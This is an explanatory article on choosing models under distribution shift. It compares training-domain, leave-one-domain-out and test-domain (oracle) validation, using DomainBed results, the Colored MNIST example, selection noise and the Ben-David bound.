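# Choosing models under distribution shift: validating on the test domain, on the training domains, or on neither

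## The problem of choosing a model for an unseen domain

In machine learning, model selection means choosing which of many trained versions of a model to keep. The usual method is to test every version on labelled examples that were not used in its training and keep the one with the highest score. This works well when the model will be used on data of the same kind. It is less reliable under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ systematically from the data its developer had. A hospital may install a classifier trained on other hospitals' scans, or a conservation project may set up a camera trap in a forest from which no photographs exist. The developer then has no labelled examples from the new hospital or forest and has to choose a version by some other measure.

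### Ordinary model selection

Fitting a model means adjusting its parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, until its predictions agree with the training data. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer has to choose before fitting, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Developers also choose when to stop training, which architecture to use and often which learning algorithm to run. For all these choices, the developer needs a way to rank the candidates, which are either trained models or hyperparameter settings.

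The standard procedure, which Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, sets out step by step, begins with a random division of the labelled data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The developer fits every candidate to the training set and measures its accuracy on the validation set. If the validation set holds n examples, each an input x with its correct label y, the score of a candidate c is

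score(c) = (number of validation examples for which c predicts y from x) / n

and the candidate with the highest score wins. The developer may then refit the winning setting on the training and validation data together, since more data usually produce a better model. The test set serves once, at the end, to estimate the accuracy of the chosen model. A developer who had used it to compare candidates would get too high an estimate from it. Where data are scarce, k-fold cross-validation replaces the single split: the developer cuts the data into k parts, trains k times with a different part held out each time, and averages the k scores.

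Ranking candidates is easier than forecasting their accuracy, because an error that affects all candidates equally doesn't change their order. Raschka gives the example of three models with accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. If a biased measurement lowers each figure by ten points, the developer still picks the best model, although 65% is a poor forecast of its accuracy. But if new conditions lower the leading model's accuracy by 20 points and the other two by 5 points each, the accuracies become 55%, 65% and 60%, and the model with the highest validation score is now the worst of the three. Distribution shift can lower accuracies equally or unequally, and a developer can't tell which from a validation score alone.

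Ordinary model selection avoids this difficulty by assuming, usually tacitly, that all examples, past and future, are drawn independently from the same distribution (that they are "i.i.d.", independent and identically distributed). *Quantitative probing* (2022), a paper on validating causal models, makes the role of this assumption explicit. If everything the model will have to classify comes from the distribution that produced the labelled data, then a held-out part of those data is a fair sample of future examples. The validation score of any one candidate then differs from its future accuracy only by chance, and the difference shrinks as the validation set grows.

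### Domains, and why the assumption fails

The assumption can fail badly even between datasets that look alike. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Torralba and Efros on collections of photographs. A classifier trained to recognise people in one collection, Caltech101, was 99.6% accurate on that collection but 11.8% accurate on another, LabelMe. Validating on held-out Caltech101 images would not have revealed this drop.

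A domain is a data source with its own joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as one hospital, one camera or one drawing style. In domain generalisation, a learner receives samples from several training domains, with distributions P₁ to P_K, and has to find a predictor with low error on a target domain from which no data are available. The K training distributions all differ from one another and from the target distribution.

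The problem came out of medicine. In *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), Blanchard, Lee and Scott considered flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that measures physical and chemical properties of single blood cells. Before a pathologist can diagnose leukaemia, someone has to separate the lymphocytes from the other cells, which experts did by hand, drawing boundaries on scatter plots. Laboratories have data from many past patients whose cells an expert has already labelled. But the distribution of measurements varies from patient to patient for biological and technical reasons, so each patient is a domain, and each new patient is an unseen domain. Blanchard and colleagues modelled this as sampling in two steps, first drawing a patient's distribution from a distribution over distributions, then drawing cells from that patient's distribution.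 They trained on 10 patients and tested on 25 others.

*Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) used the same example and gave the problem its name. It distinguished the problem from domain adaptation, in which the developer fits the model to data from the target domain. Those data are typically unlabelled, according to the definitions in *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025). Muandet and colleagues objected that a laboratory would have to repeat the adaptation for every new patient. Zhou and colleagues add that target data often do not exist when the model is built. For example, nobody can collect street scenes in advance from every city in every kind of weather.

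The line between domain adaptation and domain generalisation is slightly blurred. Blanchard and colleagues' predictor takes in the new patient's whole unlabelled sample along with the cell to be classified, so it uses target data, but only at prediction time. Most later definitions of domain generalisation are stricter. The difference between the two tasks matters a great deal for model selection, because a developer doing domain adaptation can at least check how each candidate behaves on real target inputs, while one doing domain generalisation has no target data to check against.

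### The three standard selection rules

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, uses "selection rule" to mean the procedure that chooses a hyperparameter setting from validation measurements. Three such rules dominate the literature, largely in the form Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) gave them in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*.

Under *training-domain validation*, the developer splits each training domain into a training part and a validation part, trains each candidate on all the training parts, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on the pooled validation parts. The developer thereby assumes that target examples follow a distribution similar to that of the training examples.

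Under *leave-one-domain-out validation*, the developer trains a model on all but one of the training domains, tests it on the one left out, repeats this for every training domain and averages the accuracies. The developer then retrains on all the training domains, using the hyperparameter setting with the best average. This method assumes that the training domains and the target domain are drawn from one population of domains, like the patients in the work of Blanchard and colleagues.

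Under *test-domain validation*, the developer keeps the candidate with the best accuracy on labelled data from the target domain. This method is also called the oracle, because a developer without target data could not use it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it a valid way to benchmark algorithms. When they do use it, they evaluate each hyperparameter setting on the target domain only once, after the last training step.

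An example in their appendix has three training domains, A, B and C, and a target domain, D. The experimenter randomly splits each of the four into a large part (A1, B1, C1, D1) and a small part (A2, B2, C2, D2).

| Selection rule | Trains each candidate on | Scores it on |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | A1, B1 and C1 | A2, B2 and C2 pooled |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | two of A1, B1 and C1, in all three combinations | the one left out, averaged over the three |
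| Test-domain validation (oracle) | A1, B1 and C1 | D2 |

Under every selection rule, the reported accuracy is the chosen model's accuracy on D1, so even oracle selection uses different images from those in the final evaluation.

The term "leave-one-domain-out" can mislead because Zhou and colleagues also use it for the final test, in which an experimenter trains on all but one domain of a benchmark and reports accuracy on the one left out. An experiment can use both procedures. If D is the test domain, it stays hidden during training and model selection, while A, B and C take turns as the validation domain.

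Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention another rule, proposed by Krueger and colleagues, which chooses the hyperparameters that do best across the domains of an external dataset. The rule's usefulness depends on how closely that dataset resembles the task.

### DomainBed

Most of the evidence on how these rules compare goes back to one experiment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that papers on domain generalisation used different datasets, network architectures and model selection methods, so readers could not compare the published accuracies. They built DomainBed, an open-source testbed for image classification that runs every algorithm under the same conditions. Their July 2020 preprint covered nine algorithms, and the version presented at ICLR 2021 covers fourteen.

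The baseline among the fourteen is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), ordinary training that minimises the average error on the pooled training data. The other thirteen change the training in some way meant to help on new domains:

- Group DRO gives more weight to domains with larger errors. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same linear classifier is optimal in every domain, and VREx approximates IRM by penalising differences in error between domains.
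- DANN, C-DANN, CORAL and MMD push the network towards features whose distribution is the same in every training domain.
- Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, SagNet randomises image style, and RSC repeatedly discards the features on which the network leans most.
- MLDG rehearses generalisation from some training domains to others, while MTL and ARM supply the classifier with a summary of the domain an image comes from.

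The seven datasets have 31 domains between them.

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | handwritten digits in red or blue; colour goes with the label in two domains and against it in the third | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | handwritten digits turned by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees | 70,000 | 10 |
| PACS | art, cartoons, photographs, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
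| VLCS | photographs from four collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, VOC2007) | 10,729 | 5 |
| Office-Home | everyday objects as art, clip art, product pictures and real photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| Terra Incognita | wild animals in front of camera traps at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs, sketches | 586,575 | 345 |

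The experimenters created the shift in the two MNIST datasets and know exactly what it is, but nobody has fully specified how the domains differ in the other five.

The experiment hides each domain in turn and treats it as the target. For every algorithm and every hidden domain, DomainBed draws 20 hyperparameter settings at random and trains a network with each. All three selection rules choose among the same 20 settings, so any difference between their results comes from how they choose. The large part of each domain contains 80% of its images and the small part 20%. Outside the MNIST datasets, every network is a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet. For these networks, the learning rate varies from 0.00001 to about 0.0003, the batch size from 8 to about 45, and the penalty that distinguishes IRM from ERM from 0.1 to 100,000.

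Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran the whole study three times, with new hyperparameter draws, initial weights and splits each time, and they report averages with standard errors. In many earlier papers, researchers had repeated only the training of a model they had already chosen, which hides how much the choice depended on luck. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report training 58,000 models in total. The 14 algorithms, 31 target domains, 20 hyperparameter settings and three repeats account for 26,040 of these. Leave-one-domain-out validation, which needs extra models for every setting, presumably accounts for much of the rest.

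### Why an algorithm needs a selection rule

Alongside the testbed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a strategy for choosing its hyperparameters, and that whoever proposes the algorithm should specify that strategy. In ordinary supervised learning, the proposer can leave hyperparameters to the user because the i.i.d. assumption gives everyone the same sound method of choosing them. Domain generalisation drops that assumption, so there is no default method. A measurement on the training domains is informative about the target only if the two are related in some particular way, so every selection rule depends on an assumption about that relation. The algorithms also depend on such assumptions, which vary between them.

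In the earlier preprint, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) make this point more strongly. They call hyperparameter selection a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, because any parameter of a model can be regarded as a hyperparameter. The IRM penalty, for example, has a wide range. IRM behaves like ERM when the penalty is near zero and becomes a different method when it is very large. Without a rule for setting the penalty, "IRM" therefore refers to a family of models, and a claim that IRM generalises well doesn't specify which of those models it is about.

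Colored MNIST shows that a selection rule can also undermine the algorithm it is used to tune. In two of its domains, colour predicts the label better than the shape of the digit does, and in the third the correlation between colour and label is reversed. If the third domain is the target, validation on held-out images from the other two favours models that rely on colour. A developer who trains an algorithm designed to ignore such unstable cues, and then selects by training-domain validation, may therefore discard the settings under which the algorithm succeeds.

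The argument requires developers to state how they select a model, but it does not establish which assumption they should make. A developer could formally comply by naming training-domain validation and giving no reason. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hold that the assumptions behind domain generalisation cannot be tested in advance, and neither can the i.i.d. assumption behind ERM. Some of the papers they reviewed did not explain how the hyperparameters were chosen. The test data may have been used to choose them, and a reader could then mistake a difference in tuning for a difference between algorithms. For work that has no justified rule yet, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend the oracle as a stopgap, provided that researchers label the results as oracle results, state how they limited access to the target domain, and do not compare the results with baselines tuned without that access.

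Zaveri argues that researchers should also disclose how they designed the selection rule. Even if a rule uses no target data to pick a model, its designer may have shaped it after seeing target results on the same benchmark. Zaveri therefore develops a rule on two datasets and fixes it before testing it on two others.

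## What each rule overstates

A selected model's validation score usually overstates its accuracy in the new domain, although people tend to read it as an estimate of that accuracy. A score from the training domains leaves out the effect of the shift, while a score from the target domain includes it, but the developer obtained the latter by using labels that a real user would not have and taking the highest of many noisy measurements. These errors differ in size and remedy, so they need separate definitions.

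### Shift gap, access gain and selection noise

For any trained model m, let S(m) be its true accuracy on the training domains and T(m) its true accuracy on the target domain, where "true" means measured over an unlimited supply of examples. A validation set gives only estimates, Ŝ(m) and T̂(m), which differ from the true values by chance. Let a be the candidate with the highest Ŝ, which training-domain validation selects, and let b be the candidate with the highest T̂, which the oracle selects from the same list.

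- The *shift gap*, S(a) − T(a), is the accuracy that model a loses on moving from the training domains to the target domain.
- The *access gain*, T(b) − T(a), is the extra target accuracy that a developer obtains by choosing with target labels.
- *Selection noise*, T̂(b) − T(b), is the amount by which the winning score on the target validation set exceeds the winner's true accuracy.

A developer who has no target data and uses training-domain validation will get an accuracy of T(a) in the new domain. Adding and subtracting terms shows how far each validation score lies from that figure:

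Ŝ(a) = T(a) + [S(a) − T(a)] + [Ŝ(a) − S(a)]

T̂(b) = T(a) + [T(b) − T(a)] + [T̂(b) − T(b)]

The training-domain score therefore exceeds T(a) by the shift gap plus some selection noise from the training-domain validation set. The oracle's score exceeds T(a) by the access gain plus selection noise.

Suppose the experimenter now tests b on target examples that were not used to choose it. The chance errors in this new sample are independent of the errors that helped b win, so the new score equals T(b) on average and contains no selection noise. It still contains the access gain, because the target labels were used to choose b. DomainBed runs its final test on fresh images, so its oracle figures include access gain but not selection noise.

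If the experimenter instead tests model a on the fresh examples, the score equals T(a) on average. This test score is fair even if the validation score used to choose a was far too high, but only if the experimenter tests once. Trying several target-blind rules and reporting the one with the best test score turns the test set into a validation set, which brings back both access gain and selection noise.

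| Reported figure | Average excess over T(a) |
|---|---|
| Winning score on the training domains, Ŝ(a) | shift gap, plus selection noise on the training domains |
| Winning score on the target validation set, T̂(b) | access gain plus selection noise |
| Accuracy of b on fresh target examples | access gain |
| Accuracy of a on fresh target examples | none |

Access gain cannot exceed the regret of training-domain validation, where regret is the target accuracy of the best available candidate minus that of the chosen one. It can be smaller, because the oracle ranks candidates by a noisy estimate and may not choose the best. It can even be negative. With photographs as the target domain in PACS, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 97.2% for ERM with training-domain validation and 96.2% with the oracle. PACS contains 1,670 photographs, so the oracle had about 334 images on which to compare candidates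 that were probably almost equally good, and one percentage point is about three images. The oracle was also restricted to the final state of each network, which may have excluded a better candidate.

### Colour against shape

The shift gap is easy to calculate for Colored MNIST because its designers chose every probability in it. Gulrajani, Lopez-Paz and two colleagues introduced the dataset in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the paper that proposed IRM. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each label with a probability of 25%. They then coloured each digit red or green (red or blue in DomainBed) so that the colour matched the resulting label in 90% of cases in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the target domain.

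A classifier that identifies every digit correctly from its shape is right 75% of the time in every domain, because a random 25% of the labels are flipped. A classifier that uses only colour is right as often as colour and label match. According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), each training domain in the original set-up has 25,000 images, so the pooled accuracy is the simple average of the accuracies in the two domains.

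| Model | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Pooled training domains | Target domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Training-domain validation selects the colour model, which has 85% validation accuracy, over the shape model, which has 75%. But the colour model's accuracy drops to 10% on the test domain, a shift gap of 75 points, while the shape model's stays at 75%. An oracle that validates on the test domain would select the shape model, for an access gain of 65 points.

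More validation images from the training domains would only let the developer measure the 85% more precisely. Combining the two cues more cleverly would not help either. A classifier has to choose between colour and shape only when they point to different labels. This happens in 32.5% of the pooled training images, with only colour right in 21.25% and only shape right in 11.25%. The colour model is therefore the most accurate classifier possible on the pooled training domains. Training-domain validation works as intended here, but it fails because the target domain does not resemble the training domains.

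The original experiment shows the same reversal in trained networks, with averages over ten runs:

| Model | Accuracy on training domains | Accuracy on target domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM has the highest accuracy on the training domains and by far the lowest on the target. The training accuracies were measured on the same images the networks were trained on, so ERM must have exceeded the 85% ceiling by memorising some of the randomly flipped labels. On held-out images from the training domains, its advantage would be smaller, but it would still have the highest accuracy.

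IRM needed a strong penalty to do well. *Fishr* (2021) reports that IRM's settings came from a random search over 50 trials, which chose a penalty weight of about 91,000. Selecting by pooled accuracy on the training domains would very likely not have chosen that value, because the penalty lowers accuracy there.

DomainBed shows how much the selection rule alone matters. In the ICLR edition, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report these results for five of the fourteen algorithms on the reversed domain:

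| Algorithm | Training-domain validation | Oracle | Access gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 28.7% | 18.7 |
| Group DRO | 10.0% | 36.8% | 26.8 |
| MMD | 9.9% | 50.6% | 40.7 |
| VREx | 10.2% | 55.2% | 45.0 |
| IRM | 10.2% | 58.5% | 48.3 |

With training-domain validation, all fourteen algorithms score between 9.8% and 10.5%, almost exactly what the colour model would score. ERM also scores 10.0% with leave-one-domain-out validation, because colour and label mostly match in both of the domains available to hold out. With test-domain (oracle) validation, the scores range from 24.9% for DANN to 58.5% for IRM.

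The access gain depends on the algorithm as well as on the data. IRM's 20 candidates evidently include some that rely much less on colour, and target labels are enough to find them. The size of IRM's lead over ERM therefore depends on the selection rule. It is 0.2 points if both use training-domain validation and 29.8 if both use the oracle. Tuning IRM with the oracle and ERM without it would give IRM a lead of 48.5 points, 18.7 of them from denying ERM the same access.

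A large access gain doesn't show that an algorithm has learned the right feature, either. With two classes of roughly equal size, guessing gives about 50%, so a network that had learned nothing would match MMD's 50.6%. The experimenters may have used target labels and still chosen a useless model because the alternatives did worse than guessing. Even the best of ERM's 20 candidates scores well below guessing. Regret and access gain only compare candidates with each other, so neither would show that all of them are poor.

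On the same dataset, training-domain validation does about as well as the oracle when either of the other two domains is the target. If the 90% domain is hidden, colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training domain and 10% in the other, or 45% on average when the domains are equally large. Colour is then nearly useless on the pooled data, so training-domain validation favours shape. ERM scores 71.7% with training-domain validation and 71.8% with the oracle. With the 80% domain hidden, it scores 72.9% under both rules. The access gain therefore depends on which domains are used for training and which is the target, and an average over all three targets hides this.

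Colored MNIST is an extreme case by design. In their 2020 preprint, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that its domains differ in which label goes with a given image, whereas the domains of the other DomainBed datasets probably differ only in what the images look like. But colour can be misleading even when the labelling stays the same. In a variant from *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), the relation between image and label is the same in every domain, and the experimenters create the correlation with colour by choosing which images to include.

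### The shift gap on ordinary data

Zaveri measured shift gaps on less artificial data. On PACS, he held out each of the four domains in turn, searched 100 hyperparameter settings by training-domain validation, and repeated the search ten times. The winning settings had a mean validation score of 94.4% and a mean target accuracy of 73.5%, a difference of about 21 points. Both figures are balanced accuracies, calculated for each class and then averaged over classes. Before the final test, he retrained each winning setting on all the training-domain data, so the two figures come from different networks with the same settings.

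Selection noise on the training domains must account for some of the 21-point gap, but it cannot account for much. The validation sets held between about 1,200 and 1,700 images, and at 94% accuracy the best of 100 equally good candidates would overstate its accuracy by less than two points even if their errors were independent. The rest of the gap comes from the shift between domains. On product reviews, where the domains were books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen products, the same procedure gave 87.7% in validation and 83.1% on the target, a gap of only 4.6 points.

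Accuracy on PACS varies widely between target domains, which the average doesn't show. Zaveri's selected models were 93.2% accurate on photographs but 52.9% accurate on sketches. Each figure is a fair test result for its own domain, but a developer who had seen only the one for photographs would have badly misjudged how well the same procedure would do on sketches.

A large shift gap is also weak evidence about regret, since an equal loss for every candidate leaves their order unchanged. Measuring regret requires testing every candidate on the target. Zaveri did so for 64 settings on each of the eight hidden domains in VLCS and Office-Home. Training-domain validation chose settings that were on average 0.9 points below the best, although the best setting was between 2.8 and 9.5 points above the median. He reports validation scores only for other datasets, so his results do not give both a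 shift gap and a regret for the same dataset. They do show that regret can be small on real photographs, whereas on Colored MNIST it is at least as large as the gain from target labels. The 0.9 figure is probably too high, if anything, because the best of 64 measured accuracies is partly due to luck.

### The best of twenty noisy scores

Luck of this kind appears even when all candidates are equally good. Take the sketches in PACS. There are 3,929 of them, and DomainBed's small part holds 20%, or 786 images. Suppose that an experimenter has 20 candidates and that each has a true accuracy of 79%, roughly what ERM achieves on this domain. The score of any one candidate then has a standard error of

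√(0.79 × 0.21 / 786) ≈ 0.0145

or about 1.5 percentage points. Some candidates will score above 79% and some below, and the experimenter keeps the highest. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The winning score will be about 81.7%, which overstates the winner's accuracy by about 2.7 points. The chance that none of the 20 scores exceeds 79% is about one in a million.

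In this example the access gain is zero, because picking a candidate at random would have done as well. The regret is also zero. If the experimenter tests the winner again on the remaining 3,143 sketches, the expected score is 79% and the apparent improvement disappears.

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates, averaging about 1.7 points for 5, 2.7 for 20 and 3.6 for 100. It shrinks with the square root of the number of validation images, so halving it takes four times as many images. On Colored MNIST, the target validation set holds about 4,700 images if the three domains are equally large. The same calculation for 20 models with 75% accuracy then gives an overstatement of 1.2 points, which is negligible beside an access gain of 48 points.

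The figure of 2.7 points for sketches is too high for real networks, because their errors are not independent. All 20 candidates face the same 786 images. If these happen to include many easy sketches, every score rises together, and the order of the candidates stays the same. Such shared luck can make a particular score too high or too low, but it does not favour the winner, and it averages out over repeated draws of the validation set. Only the errors that differ between candidates contribute to the systematic overstatement. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the expected overstatement shrinks to

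1.87 × 1.45 × √(1 − ρ) points.

The correlation depends on how often one candidate is right about an image and another is wrong. If their errors were independent, this would happen on 33% of the images (2 × 0.79 × 0.21). Networks that start from the same pretrained weights and train on the same pictures will usually differ less often. If each pair differed on 10% of the images, the correlation would be about 0.7 and the overstatement about 1.5 points. Differences in quality usually reduce the overstatement further. A candidate that is clearly better than all the others would be selected without a lucky score, so its score is close to the truth, and settings that train badly never score high enough to be selected.

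Selection noise can also make the wrong candidate win. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, treat both effects as a form of overfitting. Just as training can fit a network's weights to accidents of the training set, a hard search for the highest validation score can fit a developer's settings to accidents of the validation set. Cawley and Talbot divide the error of a selection criterion into bias, which persists on average, and variance, which changes from sample to sample. Researchers often ask that a criterion be unbiased, but the paper shows that low variance is at least as important, because a search can exploit variance. It adds that some common ways of evaluating models are unreliable for this reason. Cawley and Talbot studied cross-validation, but they expect the result to hold for any criterion optimised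 on a finite sample.

Their work predates DomainBed and does not deal with unseen domains, but its distinction between bias and variance fits the two rules well. Before selection, the oracle's score is an unbiased estimate of a candidate's target accuracy, with a standard error of 1.5 points in the sketch example. The training-domain score for the same task comes from about 1,200 images of art, cartoons and photographs. At 94% accuracy, its standard error is only about 0.7 points, but its bias as an estimate of target accuracy is very large.

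The size of that bias matters less for choosing a model than whether it differs between candidates, as in Raschka's example of three models. It differs by 75 points between the colour model and the shape model, and no reduction in variance could make up for that. When the shift affects the candidates almost equally, a small validation set from the target domain could well lead to worse choices than a large one from the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz encountered the variance problem when they tried giving the oracle fewer images.

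Training also adds noise. Two networks with identical hyperparameters will differ if they start from different random weights or see the images in a different order. Zaveri retrained selected settings with several random seeds and found that target accuracy typically varied with a standard deviation of 2.3 points on Terra Incognita and 1.2 points on SVIRO, a collection of images of car interiors. A larger validation set does not reduce this variation. A network that came out well by chance really is more accurate, so a developer who deploys it keeps the benefit. But a developer who keeps only the hyperparameters and retrains, as leave-one-domain-out validation requires, should expect an average result.

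DomainBed's figures for sketches are free of selection noise because the chosen models were scored on fresh images. ERM scores 79.3% with training-domain validation and 82.7% with the oracle, an access gain of 3.4 points, though each figure has a standard error of about one point. Reporting the oracle's winning validation score instead would have added selection noise to this gain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also repeated the ERM experiment on PACS with 100 settings instead of 20. Averaged over the four target domains, accuracy with training-domain validation hardly changed, from 85.5% to 85.2%, while accuracy with the oracle rose from 86.7% to 88.0%. The access gain grew from 1.2 to 2.8 points. This is weak evidence because the smaller search was repeated only three times, but it is what one would expect if some of the extra settings do better on the target and only target labels can identify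 them.

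## The case for validating on the training domains

A developer without labels from the test domain can't get the improvement that comes from validating on it. The simplest remaining rule is to validate on the training domains, and *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports that most current methods do this. The selected model's validation score usually overestimates its performance on the test domain, but choosing a model only requires that the scores rank the candidates usefully.

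### The procedure

In DomainBed, the experimenter trains every candidate on 80% of each training domain, pools the remaining 20% of each into one validation set, and keeps the candidate with the highest accuracy on that set. The experimenter can also use this set to decide when to stop training. Lyu and colleagues recorded validation results every 100 or 300 steps in runs of 5,000 steps, so each run supplied many candidates without extra training.

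Pooling gives more weight to large domains. If domain k has nₖ validation images and a candidate classifies a fraction aₖ of them correctly, its score is

(n₁a₁ + … + n_K a_K) / (n₁ + … + n_K)

Suppose that photographs are the target domain in PACS. The art and cartoon domains have 4,392 images between them and the sketch domain has 3,929, so sketches make up 47% of the validation set. A model that is 3 points better than another on sketches but 2 points worse on both art and cartoons would score about 0.4 points higher on the pooled images. It would score about 0.3 points lower if the developer averaged the three domain accuracies instead. Pooling favors the model that is better on sketches because the dataset contains so many of them, even though they are presumably the poorest guide to photographs.

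### The practical arguments

The main argument for the rule is that target data cannot leak into model selection, because every validation score comes from the training domains. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adopted it for this reason in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, where they re-evaluated ten algorithms to compare them fairly. Target data can still influence the result if an experimenter draws up the list of candidates after seeing target results.

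Yu and colleagues concede that the rule is not the only right way to select a model and may not be the best, since accuracy on held-out training-domain data may not match accuracy on the target. They point to a similar problem in subpopulation shift, where the groups in the data stay the same but their proportions change. Idrissi and colleagues found that, under this kind of shift, choosing by average validation accuracy can give much worse models than choosing by accuracy on the worst group. Yu and colleagues regard worst-group selection as a kind of oracle, at least for methods that claim to need no group labels. In domain generalisation, the developer usually knows which domain each training image comes from, so choosing by accuracy on the worst training domain would require no extra information.

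They adopted the rule to compare algorithms fairly. But for a hospital that wants one good classifier, a rule with high regret is a bad rule even if it leaks nothing.

Training-domain validation also takes less computation. With three training domains and 20 settings, it requires 20 training runs, whereas leave-one-domain-out validation requires 61, including one to retrain the winner. With five training domains, as in DomainNet, training-domain validation still requires 20 runs, but leave-one-domain-out requires 101. Leaving out two of the five at a time would take 201, because there are ten pairs, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the number of domains to leave out would itself become a hyperparameter. Yu and colleagues reduce the computation further by training ten settings and then repeating the best one twice with new random seeds, for a total of 12 networks for each algorithm and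 split of the domains, compared with 60 under DomainBed's standard protocol.

Another advantage is that the developer keeps the same network that scored best. Leave-one-domain-out validation scores networks that were each trained without one domain, and the best learning rate or penalty for two domains may not be the best for three. Under training-domain validation, the validation images come from the same mixture of domains as the final model's training images. The match is exact if training gives every image equal weight. A developer who trains on equal numbers of images from each domain would have to average the domain accuracies to keep the match. The drawback is that the validation set contains no new domain, so it can't show which candidates would perform badly on one.

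Other researchers can also easily repeat a model choice made by validating on the training domains. They need the training data, the list of settings and the random split. To repeat an oracle selection, they would also need to know how often, and at which points in training, the experimenter consulted the target labels. Developers with no target data can validate on the training domains too, so the published accuracy describes a method they could use.

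Training-domain validation did fairly well in DomainBed, where all fourteen algorithms had a higher average accuracy with it than with leave-one-domain-out validation. For ERM, the averages over the seven datasets were 66.6% and 63.2%. Without Colored MNIST, that gap shrinks from 3.4 points to about 1.5. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that these results do not make training-domain validation the right rule, because the oracle did better still.

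They also found that replacing an 18-layer ResNet with a 50-layer one raised ERM's target accuracy on all five datasets not based on MNIST, by between 1.7 and 6.5 points. They suggest that better accuracy on data from the training domains is a dominant factor behind better accuracy on new domains. If so, choosing by training-domain accuracy is sensible when candidates differ greatly in quality. But a comparison of two architectures is much weaker evidence for choosing this way among candidates whose accuracies differ by only a point.

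### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

For theoretical support, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a bound from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. The theorem concerns classification into two classes, with one training domain S and one target domain T. Let H be a fixed class of classifiers, and let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the error rates of a classifier h in the two domains. Then every h in H satisfies

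ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- *Training-domain error*, ε_S(h), is one minus the accuracy that training-domain validation estimates.
- *Divergence*, d(S, T), measures how differently the inputs of the two domains look to classifiers in H. Any two classifiers disagree on some fraction of the training inputs and on some fraction of the target inputs. The term ½ d(S, T) is the largest difference between these two fractions that any pair in H can produce. Estimating it takes unlabelled inputs from both domains, and the estimate adds a sampling term to the bound that shrinks as the samples grow.
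- *Best joint error*, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in H achieves. If it is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains, and a developer can't expect to find a good one for the target by training on S alone. Measuring λ takes target labels.

The proof compares h with h*, the classifier with the lowest joint error. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the training domain by at most ½ d(S, T). On the training domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the corresponding error terms gives the bound.

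Let B stand for ½ d(S, T) + λ. Since B is the same for every classifier in H, the candidate with the lowest training-domain error also has the lowest upper bound on its target error. This doesn't guarantee that the rule picks the candidate with the lowest target error, because an upper bound only limits how high each error can be. For example, if B is 20 points and two candidates have training-domain errors of 5% and 8%, their target errors can be at most 25% and 28%. The actual target errors could be 24% and 10%, in which case the rule would pick the worse candidate.

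Ben-David and colleagues also show that ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) differ by at most B. Choosing the candidate with the lowest training-domain error therefore has a regret of at most 2B, which is a useful guarantee when B is small. But the theorem guarantees the order of two candidates only if their training-domain errors differ by more than 2B. Even if B were only 2 points, it would not guarantee the order of candidates less than 4 points apart, and the leading candidates in a search are often closer than that.

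Every term can be calculated for the colour and shape models of Colored MNIST. Here H contains all classifiers that use only these two cues, and S is the pooled training domains. The two models disagree on 32.5% of the training images and 70% of the target images, which is the largest change in disagreement for any pair in H. The shape model has the lowest joint error, with 25% in each domain.

| | Colour model | Shape model |
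|---|---|---|
| Training-domain error | 15% | 25% |
| Half the divergence | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Best joint error | 50% | 50% |
| Upper bound on target error | 102.5% | 112.5% |
| Actual target error | 90% | 25% |

The theorem holds, but bounds above 100% exclude nothing, and the colour model has the lower one.

The bound is also a poor guide for real networks. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab calculated its terms for about 12,000 ERM networks trained on Rotated MNIST, VLCS and PACS in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021). They measured divergence and best joint error on each network's internal features, so both terms varied between candidates. When the bounds were loose, it was because the divergence was large. The best joint error was usually small, which means that some classifier using those features would have worked in both domains.

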